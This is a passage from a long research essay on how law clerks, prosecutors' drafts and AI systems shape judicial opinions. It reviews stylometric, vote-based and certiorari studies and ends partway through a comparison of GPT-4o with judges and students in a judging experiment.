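Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, tested this on 25,407 decisions from 1792 to 2008, using 307 function words. They compared each justice's profile for one year with the same justice's profile for all other years, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, they multiplied each word's share in one profile by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the word's share in the other profile, then added up the results. They averaged the divergences in both directions to get a score that is zero for identical profiles and grows as they differ more.

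Carlson and colleagues found that as clerks took on a larger role, individual justices' writing styles became less consistent from year to year, while the opinions the whole Court issued within any one year became more alike. They suggest that clerks could explain both trends. Replacing four clerks a year would make a justice's style less consistent, and clerks in different chambers write like one another, which would make the justices' opinions more similar.

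Length is less of a problem for the first trend. Word rates are steadier in longer texts, which should have made recent justices look more consistent. Carlson and colleagues also controlled for how much each justice wrote. But the steadier word rates could help explain why opinions from the same year became more alike.

The timing only loosely matches the history of clerks' work. Carlson and colleagues tested whether the trend within years changed at three points when historians think the clerk's job changed (1885, 1919 and 1952), and it did at all three. When they estimated a single date from the data, they got 1926. More clerks per justice went with less consistency, but only until about 1940. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which clerks became major drafters in the 1950s. Carlson and colleagues reply that an extra clerk may matter less once clerks are an established part of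 chambers.

Other things changed over the same period. Carlson and colleagues found a "style of the time", in which justices write more like their contemporaries than like justices from other eras, whoever drafts the opinions. Dissents (opinions by justices who disagree with the result) also became much more common, and the same justice writes differently in a dissent than in a majority opinion. Carlson and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of clerks from the effects of these other changes. Phillips (2019), in an undergraduate thesis, found little evidence that delegation had grown over recent decades or as justices aged, but found large differences between justices.

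### Looking for particular clerks

Researchers who know which clerk worked on which case can look more directly for that clerk's style. In *Ghostwriters on the court?*, Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002) examined first drafts that Justices Lewis Powell and Thurgood Marshall sent to their colleagues in the 1985 term. As Carlson and colleagues describe the method, Wahlbeck and colleagues used Powell's records and the authorship of Marshall's bench memos to work out which of nine clerks had probably helped with each of 71 opinions. They then compared eight features, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and use of footnotes, to see whether drafts by the same clerk resembled each other.

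They did, and more clearly for Marshall's clerks than for Powell's. This makes sense, because Powell had several clerks work on each opinion while Marshall reputedly left most of the writing to one. The result is good evidence that clerks' styles reached the drafts other justices read. But Wahlbeck and colleagues compared clerks only with one another and not with the justices' own writing, so they couldn't measure how much of each draft was the justice's own.

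Wahlbeck and colleagues also found that clerks' styles were easiest to detect in separate opinions, such as dissents. Rosenthal and Yoon had taken the low variability of dissents as a sign that justices delegate them less. The later finding suggests the opposite and is more direct evidence, though it comes from only two justices and one term. Dissents are also shorter, which lowers their variability scores.

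In an unpublished 2014 paper that Carlson and colleagues summarise, Ian Sulam built style profiles of clerks from their memos on petitions to the Court, and of justices from their books, articles and earlier opinions. In nearly every case the opinions were closer to the justice's profile than to the clerks'. Plagiarism software also traced only 3.7 percent of the opinions' text to the clerks' petition memos, compared with 6.6 percent to the parties' briefs and 7.2 percent to the lower court's opinion. These results may understate the clerks' role, because the earlier opinions in a justice's profile could be clerks' work too. A petition memo is also a different kind of document from a draft opinion, so a clerk may have written both without copying from one to the other.

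### A judge who revealed the answers

The cleanest test uses the opinions of Judge Easterbrook, who writes his own but lets each clerk draft one, usually near the end of the clerk's year. In *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship*, Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012) tried to identify the clerks' drafts before Easterbrook told them which they were.

For each year from 1984 to 2010, researchers ranked Easterbrook's opinions from the oddest to the most typical, using rare words, function words, punctuation and a combined measure of the 100 most common words. To test the method, they added one opinion by another judge of the same court to each year's set. The other judges' opinions ranked at about the 26th percentile on average, where lower means odder and guessing would give 50. In eight of the 26 years, the other judge's opinion ranked as the oddest.

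The real clerk drafts averaged about the 45th percentile, barely better than guessing. Bodwin and colleagues report this result as significant only at the 90 percent level, weaker than the usual 95. Their detector might have been good at identifying other judges but poor at identifying clerks, so they retrained it on half of the known clerk drafts and tested it on the other half. The average improved from 45 to 40, which could easily be chance.

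So after Easterbrook's editing, drafts by clerks who had spent most of a year with him read more like his own writing than his fellow judges' opinions did. Bodwin and colleagues can't say how much of the resemblance came from the clerks imitating him and how much from his editing. Most clerks start drafting earlier in the year, and many judges probably edit less, so other clerks' drafts may be easier to spot. But the study shows that stylometry can miss a draft known to be a clerk's, which may be why Rehnquist's score was so low.

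### Who wrote the unsigned opinions?

The US Supreme Court doesn't sign 10 to 15 percent of its opinions. Avraham, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil*, tried to identify which justices wrote them. According to Texas Law's *AI Unmasks Unsigned Supreme Court Opinions*, they took a language model already trained on legal documents and trained it further on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices, from 1994 to 2024. For the four newest justices, they added opinions from lower courts. The model identified the right justice for 91 percent of the opinions whose authors were known.

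They then applied the model to well-known opinions whose authorship was uncertain. *Bush v. Gore* settled the presidential election of 2000, and scholars had guessed that Kennedy or O'Connor wrote its unsigned majority opinion. The model gave Kennedy a 70 percent chance of having written the legal analysis, attributed the statement of facts to Rehnquist with near certainty, and gave O'Connor a 1 percent chance of having written any of it. *Trump v. Anderson* kept Donald Trump on Colorado's primary ballot in 2024. Observers had suspected John Roberts or Brett Kavanaugh, but the model gave Samuel Alito a 90 percent chance of having written both the statement of facts and the legal analysis. It also attributed one of two opinions on COVID-19 restrictions to Alito, and the other to Amy Coney Barrett or Clarence Thomas.

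The 91 percent figure may not carry over to these cases because it comes from signed opinions, most of which have one justice in charge. Several justices may contribute to an unsigned opinion, or deliberately write it in a neutral voice, and nobody outside the Court can check who wrote it. Two studies disagree about who wrote the joint dissent in the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act. *Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques* (2012) relied on characteristic words and phrases instead of function words alone. MIT CSAIL's *New Research Sheds Lights on Unsigned Judicial Opinions* reports that this study used 568 opinions from 2005 to 2011 and named Kennedy and Scalia as the likely authors. Avraham and colleagues attribute four of the dissent's five parts to Alito and Scalia together, and the other to Kennedy. Their model learned from far more opinions, but that doesn't prove it right about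 this dissent.

Even a correct answer would identify the justice's chambers, not the person who wrote the words. The model learned what "an Alito opinion" looks like from opinions that Alito signed, including any that his clerks drafted. If an Alito clerk wrote *Trump v. Anderson* in the chambers' usual style, the right answer would still be Alito.

Ronen Avraham, the law professor who led the project, worries that justices will respond by using AI to disguise their style. That would make attribution harder, whether or not software can detect AI-written text.

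### Writing the words and controlling the result

A judge who decides the result and the reasons before a clerk drafts the opinion keeps real authority, even though the function words are the clerk's. Another judge might accept a clerk's recommendation to rule against a warehouse worker without opening the record, then write the opinion alone. A stylometric test would correctly identify the second judge as the writer but would not show that the clerk had decided the case.

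Function words are an especially poor guide to who controlled the result because researchers chose them for having little to do with content. Adding one "not" to a 4,000-word opinion can reverse its holding but changes the rate of "not" by only 0.025 percentage points. Replacing "which" with "that" throughout the opinion would change the profile far more.

Carlson and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they say that writing an opinion doesn't necessarily let a clerk influence its substance, though influence over style may be a sign of influence over substance. Their findings on yearly turnover do bear on the replacement question. If they're right about the cause, the wording of an opinion depends partly on which clerk was there that year. But this could be true even if every justice would have voted the same way with any clerk.

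Rosenthal and Yoon quote Posner's view that Americans "could not care less" who writes opinions, provided that judges decide the outcome. Rehnquist said that a justice must also keep control of "the explanation of the outcome". A story in *The Brethren*, Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong's 1979 book about the Court, shows why. When someone told Marshall that his view of the right to privacy conflicted with one of his earlier opinions, he allegedly replied that the earlier opinion wasn't his but that of a clerk from the previous term. If the story is true, lower courts had to follow a clerk's statement of the law that the justice who signed it didn't accept. Counting function words couldn't distinguish that opinion from one that a clerk wrote after Marshall had settled every point.

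## Do law clerks and other drafters change what judges decide?

Function words can't show whether a clerk changed the result of a case, so political scientists have compared the justices' votes with their clerks' politics. If clerks have influence, a justice should vote more conservatively in years with more conservative clerks. But conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks, so votes and clerks' politics would be correlated even if no clerk ever changed a justice's mind.

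### A survey of former clerks

Peppers and Zorn (2008), in *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, present evidence that Supreme Court clerks had influence, which Todd Peppers had doubted in a book two years earlier. They mailed a one-page survey to about 1,000 former clerks, asking which party had been closer to their views during the clerkship. Of the 532 who named a party, 397 chose the Democrats and 135 the Republicans. Peppers and Zorn estimated the other clerks' likely party from facts such as sex, law school and the justice's ideology.

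The survey confirmed that justices hire like-minded clerks. A typical clerk had a 51 percent chance of being a Republican when working for the most conservative justices, and a 12 percent chance when working for the most liberal.

Peppers and Zorn looked at votes from the 1953 to 2005 terms, using a score that fixes each justice's ideology at the time of appointment. The predicted chance of a liberal vote rose from 39 percent with all-Republican clerks to 52 percent with all-Democratic clerks. It rose from 34 percent for the most conservative justice to 62 percent for the most liberal. In these published estimates, the clerks' effect is 13 points, close to half of the justice's own 28. Their working paper, *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2006), had put it at roughly a third.

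This effect is surprisingly large, and like-minded hiring could have inflated it. Suppose a justice's views change, so that she casts 40 percent liberal votes in her first ten years and 60 percent in her next ten. Because she keeps hiring people who agree with her, 25 percent of her early clerks are Democrats, and 75 percent of her later ones are. Her clerks never change her mind. But a researcher who treats her ideology as fixed will see her share of liberal votes rise by 20 percentage points while her share of Democratic clerks rises by 50. The researcher will wrongly conclude that replacing an all-Republican staff with an all-Democratic one would raise her share of liberal votes by 40 points.

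Peppers and Zorn warn about this in a footnote, and they tried other measures of the justices' views. With the fixed score, having all-Republican rather than all-Democratic clerks cut the odds of a liberal vote by 40 percent. With a score that changes every year, it cut them by about 25 percent. The yearly score has the opposite flaw, because it is based on the justices' votes. If clerks changed some of those votes, the score would treat part of their influence as the justice's own ideology.

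### Using the date of hiring

In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019) found a better way to separate clerks' influence from justices' hiring of like-minded clerks. (The title comes from Rehnquist, who dismissed "the specter of the law clerk as a legal Rasputin" in cases the Court had agreed to decide.) Justices usually choose their clerks well before the job starts. A justice who hires someone in 2014 for a clerkship beginning in July 2015 can only go by her own views in 2014. If she unexpectedly moves to the right in late 2015, that can't have affected whom she hired.

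Bonica and colleagues therefore compared changes from one term to the next:

change in the justice's share of conservative votes = β × change in the clerks' average ideology + changes common to all justices that term + the justice's own long-run trend + everything else

Here β is the clerks' influence. "Everything else" includes unexpected shifts in the justice's views, and the estimate of β is sound only if those shifts are unrelated to the change in clerks. This is plausible because justices hire clerks some time before the clerks start work.

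Bonica and colleagues used political donations to measure ideology. Their method places candidates on a left–right scale by how many donors they share, then places each donor by which candidates they gave to. One unit on the scale is one standard deviation among American donors. They found donations for 72 percent of the 1,599 people who clerked between 1960 and 2009, compared with about 5 percent of the general public. The average clerk scored −0.50, slightly to the right of Bill Clinton at −0.68.

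They matched these scores to 66,209 votes and estimated β at 0.010, so clerks who are one unit more conservative add about 1 percentage point to a justice's share of conservative votes. For the average justice, the most liberal and most conservative sets of clerks were 1.96 units apart. Replacing the most liberal set with the most conservative would add about 2 percentage points to a baseline of 47 percent, a relative increase of about 4 percent. For the replacement question, this is a net change of about 2 votes in every 100.

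That is far below Peppers and Zorn's 13 points. The two figures don't describe quite the same exchange of clerks, but changes in the justices' own views probably explain some of the gap. Bonica and colleagues' estimate fell from 1.7 points per unit to 1.0 when they used a better method, comparing changes instead of levels and allowing for trends in each justice's views.

Several checks support the smaller estimate. Bonica and colleagues found no clear relationship between a justice's votes and the politics of clerks who worked for the justice a year or two earlier or later. There should be one if shifts in the justice's own views explained the estimate. A sample of former clerks reported receiving their offers an average of ten months before starting, so some justices were still hiring after the previous term had begun. The estimate stayed at 1.0 when limited to cases argued from January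 onwards, by which time most justices had finished hiring, though the margin of error was wider.

The donations are a weaker part of the study. Few clerks donate before their clerkship, so most of the scores reflect money they gave afterwards, and a year with a conservative justice might have changed their politics. Scores based on donations within five years of the clerkship gave a similar result, 1.2 points. But when Bonica and colleagues predicted each clerk's ideology from facts settled before the job, such as law school and previous judge, the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect.

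The missing clerks probably push the estimate in the other direction, making a real effect look smaller, because the average for each chambers is partly guesswork if 28 percent of clerks have no score. In a simulation, a true effect of 2 points per unit produced an estimate of 1 point, which is what Bonica and colleagues observed. Clerks' influence on votes could therefore be twice the main estimate, which would still be modest.

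### Persuasion or delegation?

The effect varies widely between cases. The table, calculated from Bonica and colleagues' estimates, shows the increase in a justice's share of conservative votes, in percentage points, from having clerks who are one unit more conservative.

| Kind of case | Effect in these cases | Effect in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| On the front page of the *New York Times* | 4.0 | 0.1 |
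| Rated "major" by *Congressional Quarterly* | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Not unanimous | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Decided 5–4 or 6–3 | 3.2 | −0.5 |

Bonica and colleagues report that replacing a justice's most liberal clerks with the most conservative has an effect of 17 percent in high-profile cases, 22 percent in legally significant ones and 12 percent when the justices are more evenly divided. These percentages seem to measure how much more clerks matter in such cases than in others. The effects within those cases work out to about 18, 21 and 9 percent. In front-page cases, the effect is nearly 8 votes in 100.

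Bonica and colleagues use this pattern to ask how clerks influence justices. Under delegation, the justice leaves the reading and research to a clerk, who may stress the facts that favor the clerk's preferred result. This influence should be greatest in minor cases, where the justice pays least attention. Under persuasion, the clerk argues for a result and the justice decides whether to accept the argument, so the clerk should have most influence when the justice is torn and the clerk cares about the outcome. Because the effect appears in important and close cases, they conclude that persuasion is the more likely explanation. They find this reassuring because a justice who takes advice still makes the decision.

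However, we would expect a near-zero effect in minor cases whether clerks had no influence there or complete control. A clerk's donations may predict how the clerk would decide an abortion case, but they are little help in predicting how the clerk would decide a dispute over pension rules. If a justice signed whatever the clerk recommended in every pension case, the clerk would decide all of them, yet the votes might show no political pattern. The results by subject fit this explanation. Clerks' politics had the clearest effects in free speech and civil rights cases, at 3.0 and 2.4 points, and no clear effect in cases about economic activity or judicial power.

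The results for close cases are also hard to interpret. In a unanimous case, the law may have been so clear that no clerk could have changed anything. Whether a case counts as close depends on how the justices voted, so a clerk who changes one vote can turn a 7–2 decision into a 6–3 one and move it into the "close" group.

In a more direct test, Bonica and colleagues estimated that clerks' effect is 1.7 points larger on justices who have them write first drafts. That difference is bigger than the average effect of clerks overall, but its margin of error runs from about −1.8 to 5.2 points, so it could be very large or nonexistent. They also tried Rosenthal and Yoon's variability score and found no clear result, but that score is a poor guide to how much a justice delegates.

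The distinction between persuasion and delegation isn't sharp. A justice convinced by a slanted memo has been persuaded, but only because someone else did the reading. Bonica and colleagues accept that persuasion and delegation can both happen in the same case. They also mention *Sanders v. United States* (1963), in which Richard Posner, then a clerk to Justice William Brennan, apparently misunderstood his instructions and drafted an opinion for the opposite result to the one the justices had agreed on. Brennan and his colleagues found the draft so convincing that they changed their votes. The case doesn't fit either description well, because Brennan hadn't left the decision to Posner and Posner wasn't trying to change anyone's mind.

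Some justices have acted as if their clerks' views matter. Kennedy sometimes had a group of conservative lawyers and judges screen his clerkship applicants, which may mean he worried about liberal clerks swaying him. Scalia often hired a liberal "counter-clerk" on purpose, apparently because he wanted someone to argue with.

### Choosing which cases to hear

Clerks have more opportunity to influence which cases the Supreme Court takes. The Court receives thousands of petitions a year and grants about 1 percent of them. Blake, Hacker and Hopwood (2015), in *Seasonal Affective Disorder*, explain that all but one of the justices then shared a "cert pool" (from *certiorari*, the legal name for this kind of review). For each petition, one randomly assigned clerk writes a memo to every chambers in the pool, summarising the case and recommending whether to grant review. Clerks in those chambers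 can add comments for their own justice.

Blake and colleagues cite David Stras's earlier finding that clerks and justices agree on more than 98 percent of petitions. This is very weak evidence about influence. If clerks recommended granting 10 petitions out of 1,000 and the justices granted 10 different ones, they would still agree on the other 980, or 98 percent.

The yearly turnover of clerks provides better evidence. New clerks arrive in July, train for a few days with the clerks they are replacing, and start on the petitions that have piled up. The justices deal with these at one long meeting in late September. In the 2008 to 2012 terms they considered about 1,850 petitions at this meeting and granted 0.6 percent of them, compared with 1.1 percent during the rest of the year.

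Some people who know the Court expected new clerks to recommend too many cases, because everything seems interesting at first. Justice Stevens instead thought "the risk-averse thing to do is to recommend not to take a case", since a clerk who recommends a bad one looks foolish. Blake and colleagues used Justice Harry Blackmun's papers from 1987 to 1993 to compare summer petitions with similar ones from other times of year. As Stevens expected, new clerks were 36 percent less likely to recommend a grant, and summer petitions were 16 percent less likely to be granted.

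This nearly answers the replacement question. If we take the two figures at face value, the justices offset more than half of the new clerks' caution but let the rest affect the outcome. The main doubt is that justices working through a whole summer's petitions at one meeting may be more inclined to deny them, whatever the memos recommend.

Two other studies suggest that justices don't follow the memos automatically. Black and Boyd, in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, used Blackmun's papers to control for how a justice was already inclined to vote. According to Blake and colleagues' summary, the study found that clerks have influence under certain strategic and ideological conditions. Black, Boyd and Bryan (2014), in *Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting*, studied petitions the justices had thought worth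 discussing. Justices were more likely to follow a recommendation that matched the other signals in the memo, and more likely to accept a recommendation to grant if it came from a clerk in an ideologically similar chambers.

That is sensible for a busy signer, and it fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the signer relies more on a drafter who wants similar things. But justices check a clerk's recommendation against signals in a memo that the same clerk wrote. A clerk who overlooks a conflict between two lower courts will probably recommend a denial, and the memo will seem to support it.

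Rehnquist had worried about slanted memos since 1957. Peppers and Zorn recount that in 1996, as Chief Justice, he wrote to the clerks to complain that they weren't sticking to the random assignment of petitions. He wanted to keep politically charged cases away from clerks who had a stake in the result.

### When one side writes the findings

Trial judges have less time for each decision than Supreme Court justices do, so drafters might have more influence on their decisions. Bonica and colleagues had the names of 12,580 people who clerked for federal trial judges, but used the names only to check whether clerks' politics change after the job. The most detailed evidence from trial courts is about a different drafter, the lawyer for one of the parties. In *verbatim adoption*, a judge signs findings or an order written by one party, with little or no change.

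In *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018) studied this in death-penalty cases from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a death sentence, the prisoner can ask a court to examine problems that the trial record doesn't show, such as a defence lawyer's failure to search for evidence. The law calls for both sides to file proposed findings of fact and conclusions of law. The trial judge should consider both, make findings and recommend whether to grant relief. The state's highest criminal court makes the final decision but usually accepts the findings, and federal courts also defer to them.

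Steiker and colleagues found complete records for 191 contested sets of findings since 1995. The prosecutors had proposed 21,275 findings and conclusions, and the judges adopted 20,261 of them word for word. In 183 of the 191 sets, the judge adopted everything. In 167, the judge signed the prosecutors' document without removing the word "proposed" from the heading. The judges recommended relief in six sets. In the other 185 they recommended denying it, and they wrote their own findings in two of those.

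These numbers don't prove that the judges failed to read the documents. Most of the prisoners' claims may have been weak, and a judge who agrees with a finding has no reason to reword it. But the average set had 111 findings, and a careful reader would surely object to one occasionally. If judges changed 1 finding in 100, only about a third of the sets would remain unchanged. For 96 percent to remain unchanged, the judges would have to change only about 1 in 2,600. The 1,014 findings they didn't adopt all come from the remaining eight sets, an average of 127 each, so the judges mostly adopted or rejected each document as a whole.

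The files also contain signs of haste. In Roger McGowen's case, the judge signed the findings six days before the prosecutors formally filed them. In Ray Freeney's, the judge signed before Freeney had submitted his own proposals, which were not due for another 13 days. Another judge wrote by hand, "I think I've previously signed this." Steiker and colleagues could confirm live hearings in only 25 instances, although many cases turned on conflicting written statements from witnesses and lawyers.

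Some errors went straight from the draft into the official record. Anthony Medina claimed that his trial lawyers should have obtained jail records showing his good behaviour. His lead lawyer replied in a written statement that this was a deliberate choice, because juries aren't impressed by such evidence. But the trial transcript showed that the defence had made exactly that argument to the jury, and that the prosecution had objected because there was no evidence for it. The statement also misspelled the name of the other defence lawyer, Jack Millin, and so did the prosecutors' filings. Steiker and colleagues conclude that the prosecutor wrote all of them. The judge adopted all 254 findings, including the misspelling. (Marcus represents Medina in federal court, but readers can check the dates and texts for themselves.)

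The state's psychologist, George Denkowski, had helped defeat Steven Butler's claim of intellectual disability. After disciplinary proceedings, Denkowski agreed to stop assessing death-row prisoners for intellectual disability. The higher court sent Butler's case back so that the trial judge could reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecutors for new findings and signed them unchanged. In at least nineteen places, the prosecutors had simply deleted the word "credible" before "affidavit of Dr. Denkowski".

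The prosecutors clearly controlled the text in these cases, but it's harder to say whether they changed the results. Most of the judges had a choice of drafts, and they nearly always chose the prosecution's rather than signing whatever arrived. Steiker and colleagues could confirm only three contested cases in which a judge adopted the prisoner's findings. Some judges had probably decided to deny relief before they saw a draft, and would have denied it with findings of their own.

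Writing those findings themselves might have changed some judges' minds, though. Martin Draughon said he had fired over a crowd while fleeing a robbery and hadn't meant to hit anyone. His new lawyers produced an expert who said the fatal bullet showed signs of a ricochet, which supported his account. A judge who had to explain why this evidence didn't matter might have held a hearing. The Harris County judge in his case signed the prosecutors' findings without one, but Draughon's claim later succeeded in federal court. We can't tell from one case how often careful review would have changed the result.

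This has also happened outside Texas. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) describes an Alabama case in which state courts adopted word for word an 89-page order written by the attorney general's office. They had received it one business day earlier, and they left the word "proposed" in the title.

### Borrowing from the briefs

Appeals judges also use the parties' words, though less heavily. According to the ABA Journal's *How federal appeals judges' opinions change as they get older*, Ryan Black, Ryan Owens and Patrick Wohlfarth used software to compare the opinions of 42 federal appeals judges with the briefs in the same cases. The judges were between 40 and 88 when they wrote the opinions. Older judges' opinions were slightly more similar to the briefs in general wording and, to a lesser degree, contained more passages copied outright.

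Black, Owens and Wohlfarth suggest that older judges may rely more on mental shortcuts. Their other explanations are that judges from earlier generations may always have borrowed more, that experienced lawyers may know how to write for long-serving judges, and that older judges may be better at recognising a good argument. If a clerk drafted the opinion, the clerk may have copied the passage from the brief, and the judge may not know where it came from.

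Copying from a brief also gives a party less control than verbatim adoption does. An appeals judge has briefs from both sides and can rule against a party while using that party's clear summary of the facts.

### What votes leave out

Most of the evidence on clerks concerns votes, which drafters can probably change less than any other part of a judge's work. Justices have firm views about who should win, and they usually vote before anyone drafts the opinion. Peppers and Zorn chose to study votes for this reason, arguing that if clerks influence even the votes, they must influence everything else. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the other effects are.

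Even for votes, the estimates leave out some of the clerks' influence. Suppose a new set of clerks changes 10 of a justice's 100 votes, making 6 more conservative and 4 more liberal. A study of ideology will find a net change of only 2, although the clerks changed 10. Mistakes also tend to cancel out in this kind of study, because a clerk who misreads statutes may help a liberal cause one month and a conservative one the next. Bonica and colleagues' estimate of 2 votes in 100 therefore measures clerks' net political influence, and could be well below the share of votes that depend on who the clerks are.

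Votes also don't show what an opinion says. A judge could rule against the warehouse worker because she missed a filing deadline, or because discrimination law doesn't cover her kind of job. She loses either way, but the second reason would also defeat later discrimination claims by anyone in a similar job. If the judge cares mainly about the result and the clerk picks the reason, the clerk has made the more important choice, and a database of votes won't record it. Bonica and colleagues list the breadth of decisions and the legal analysis in opinions as questions for future research.

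Findings of fact may be the easiest part of a judge's decision for a drafter to change. Who wins is a single question that the judge can hardly avoid thinking about. Sets of findings in Harris County averaged more than a hundred statements, and checking one of them could mean going back to a trial transcript from years before.

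## How well does the law clerk comparison fit an AI drafter?

The evidence on clerks applies to AI only if an AI system resembles a clerk in the ways that give a drafter real authority. Some lawyers think the resemblance is close enough for the comparison to hold. Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs in his own style, found them "not bad", and wrote a newspaper column about how much this horrified him. In *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, McCormack (2026) replied that all his objections apply just as strongly to law clerks and to staff attorneys, who do similar work for a court as a whole.

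### The same job with a different drafter

McCormack, a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, points out that clerks and staff attorneys prepare bench memos and tentative rulings every day, and that judges review, revise and sign them. A judge who receives an AI system's draft has the same right to reject it. On this view nothing changes in principle, and McCormack attributes Gilbert's unease to taste. Lessig, a law professor quoted in Willison's *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (2026), makes a similar point about writing in general. He argues that everyone knows important people have staff who write for them, so it's inconsistent to shame ordinary people for using AI.

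McCormack also compares AI drafting with what courts offer now. She describes a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months, and a convicted defendant whose motion has waited two years because nobody has time to read it. If the realistic alternative is no decision at all, an AI draft may be worth having even if a good clerk would have written a better one.

But the comparison defends AI drafting only as far as judges were right to sign other people's drafts. McCormack writes that no one has called the practice an abdication of judicial authority, yet people have complained about clerks' influence since at least 1957. The Harris County judges also had formal authority when they signed prosecutors' findings with "proposed" still in the heading.

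Changing the drafter can also change the work. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, accepts that judges already sign "ratified rationalizations", meaning reasons that someone else wrote and the judge endorsed afterwards. He compares a judge's chambers to a painter's studio, where the master signs what the apprentices produce. But he notes that clerks changed judging, and that opinions became longer, more alike and fuller of citations once justices had clerks and laptops. Moving from clerks to AI drafters could easily change opinions as much.

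### What judges know about their clerks

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the signer checks less when the drafter is good, which makes sense only if the signer knows how good the drafter is. Judges learn about a clerk first by reading the applicant's writing, calling former professors, and interviewing the applicant. They then train the clerk, and can ask which parts of the record the clerk read and which arguments seemed weak. After a few months, a judge may know that one clerk is careless with dates and another overrates clever arguments.

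A judge may have no say in which AI system the court buys, and the supplier can replace the underlying model without the judge noticing. What the judge learned about the old model's mistakes may not apply to the new one. Clerks also leave, usually after a year, but the judge knows when they do.

In principle, judges could know far more about an AI drafter's error rate than about a clerk's, because a court could run a model on a thousand old cases and count its mistakes, a test no clerk would agree to. In practice, few judges can do this. An article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, argues that judges lack a secure environment under the judiciary's control where they can compare leading models and study their failures before using them widely in live cases.

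A federal clerk must also keep the court's confidences and stay out of cases in which they have a personal interest, and a serious lapse could damage their career. An AI system has no career to damage. Its supplier may owe the court something under a contract, but nobody in the drafter's position will worry about whether the draft was right.

This may be part of why clerks notice things that nobody asked them about. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel, a judge, describes giving a new case to an AI tool connected to a legal research database. He told it to verify the authorities the parties cited, research the law independently, summarise the record, build a timeline, and only then write a neutral bench memo without recommending a result. The tool did all of this well, with no obvious hallucinations. Then his clerk said, "Judge, I think this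 matter is moot." She was right, because the court no longer had a live dispute to resolve.

Schlegel says he may add a step telling the tool to check for mootness. He thinks the deeper difference would remain, because his clerk looked beyond the assignment without being told to. The extra step would catch moot cases, but not other kinds of problems he hadn't thought of.

Schlegel's clerk caught a problem in a memo that Schlegel had found impressive, but this is one case, and the clerk was experienced. Clerks miss such things too, as Josh Blackman did with the waived issue. Schlegel had also told his tool to stay within narrow limits, so the result may be due as much to the instructions as to the model. A fairer test would give the same files to clerks and to an AI system told to raise anything that looked wrong. Until someone runs that test, the episode is better evidence that both kinds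 of drafter are worth keeping than of how often either misses something.

### One model in a hundred chambers

Across a whole court, 100 judges hire at least 100 different clerks but might all use the same AI model. This difference may matter more than those between a single clerk and a single AI drafter.

Suppose 100 chambers each decide 10 close employment cases a year. Without a drafter, each judge would find for the worker in 5. Each drafter favours one side just enough to change one result in ten. A judge whose clerk favours workers finds for the worker 6 times, and a judge whose clerk favours employers does so 4 times.

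If the clerks split evenly, workers win 50 × 6 + 50 × 4 = 500 of the 1,000 cases, the same number as without clerks. If a single model that leans towards employers replaces all the clerks, workers win 4 cases in every chambers, or 400 in total. Each judge is as easy to influence as before, but the drafters' net effect on the court has gone from zero to 100 cases.

Clerks won't split exactly evenly, but if each one's leaning is like a coin toss, workers will usually win between 480 and 520 cases. The typical error from independent leanings grows with the square root of the number of chambers, while the error from a shared leaning grows in proportion to the number of chambers. In a court four times as large, the typical error from clerks would double from about 10 cases to 20, but the error from the model would rise from 100 to 400.

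Real clerks aren't independent, however. They come from similar law schools, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about three to one in Peppers and Zorn's survey. If three-quarters of the clerks in the example favoured workers, workers would win 550 cases. The clerks' leanings would cancel only partly, leaving a shift half as large as the model's.

When chambers share one AI model, they share its mistakes. Suppose the same legal rule comes up once in each of 100 chambers, and each clerk has a 5 percent chance of misreading it. About 5 chambers get a wrong draft, and the losing lawyers can point to the other 95 judges, who read the rule correctly. If all 100 chambers instead use a single model that always reads the rule the same way, there is a 95 percent chance that no drafts are wrong and a 5 percent chance that all of them are. The average is 5 wrong drafts either way, but when all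 100 are wrong, no conflicting decision alerts an appeals court to the problem.

A model shared across chambers has some advantages for litigants. Their chances no longer depend on which chambers gets the case, and one correction to the model could fix every later draft. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and an appeals court that uses the same model may well repeat it.

It's unclear how uniform AI drafts would be. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2026) note that human judges differ because of their experience and outlook, while repeated runs of one model differ only by chance. When they repeated 100 runs with the same settings, 24 outcomes changed. Such chance variation can make a model quite inconsistent from case to case, but it doesn't change the model's average leaning.

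Using several models might help if they make different mistakes. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) had models predict missing contract terms and found that differently trained models kept giving the same answer. But that answer was usually right, so much of the agreement came from the models being correct. To measure shared error, researchers would need to know how often the models gave the same wrong answer.

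### How a model decides a case alone

The direction of a shared leaning matters as much as its size. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran looked for a shared leaning by giving a model a case that human judges had already decided in an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

Spamann and Klöhn adapted a real war crimes case. A military chief had supplied an allied army that attacked civilians, and a trial court convicted him of aiding its crimes. He appealed, arguing that he had not specifically directed his help towards those crimes. Each participant acted as an appeals judge and either upheld or reversed the conviction.

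The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants read an earlier decision that supported the conviction by saying the law doesn't require "specific direction", while others read one saying it does. The defendant was either a sympathetic man who regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, or an unsympathetic one who mocked the court. His later behaviour should make little or no legal difference.

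Spamann and Klöhn tested 31 US federal judges and, later, 91 law students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and estimates in *Judge AI*.

| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
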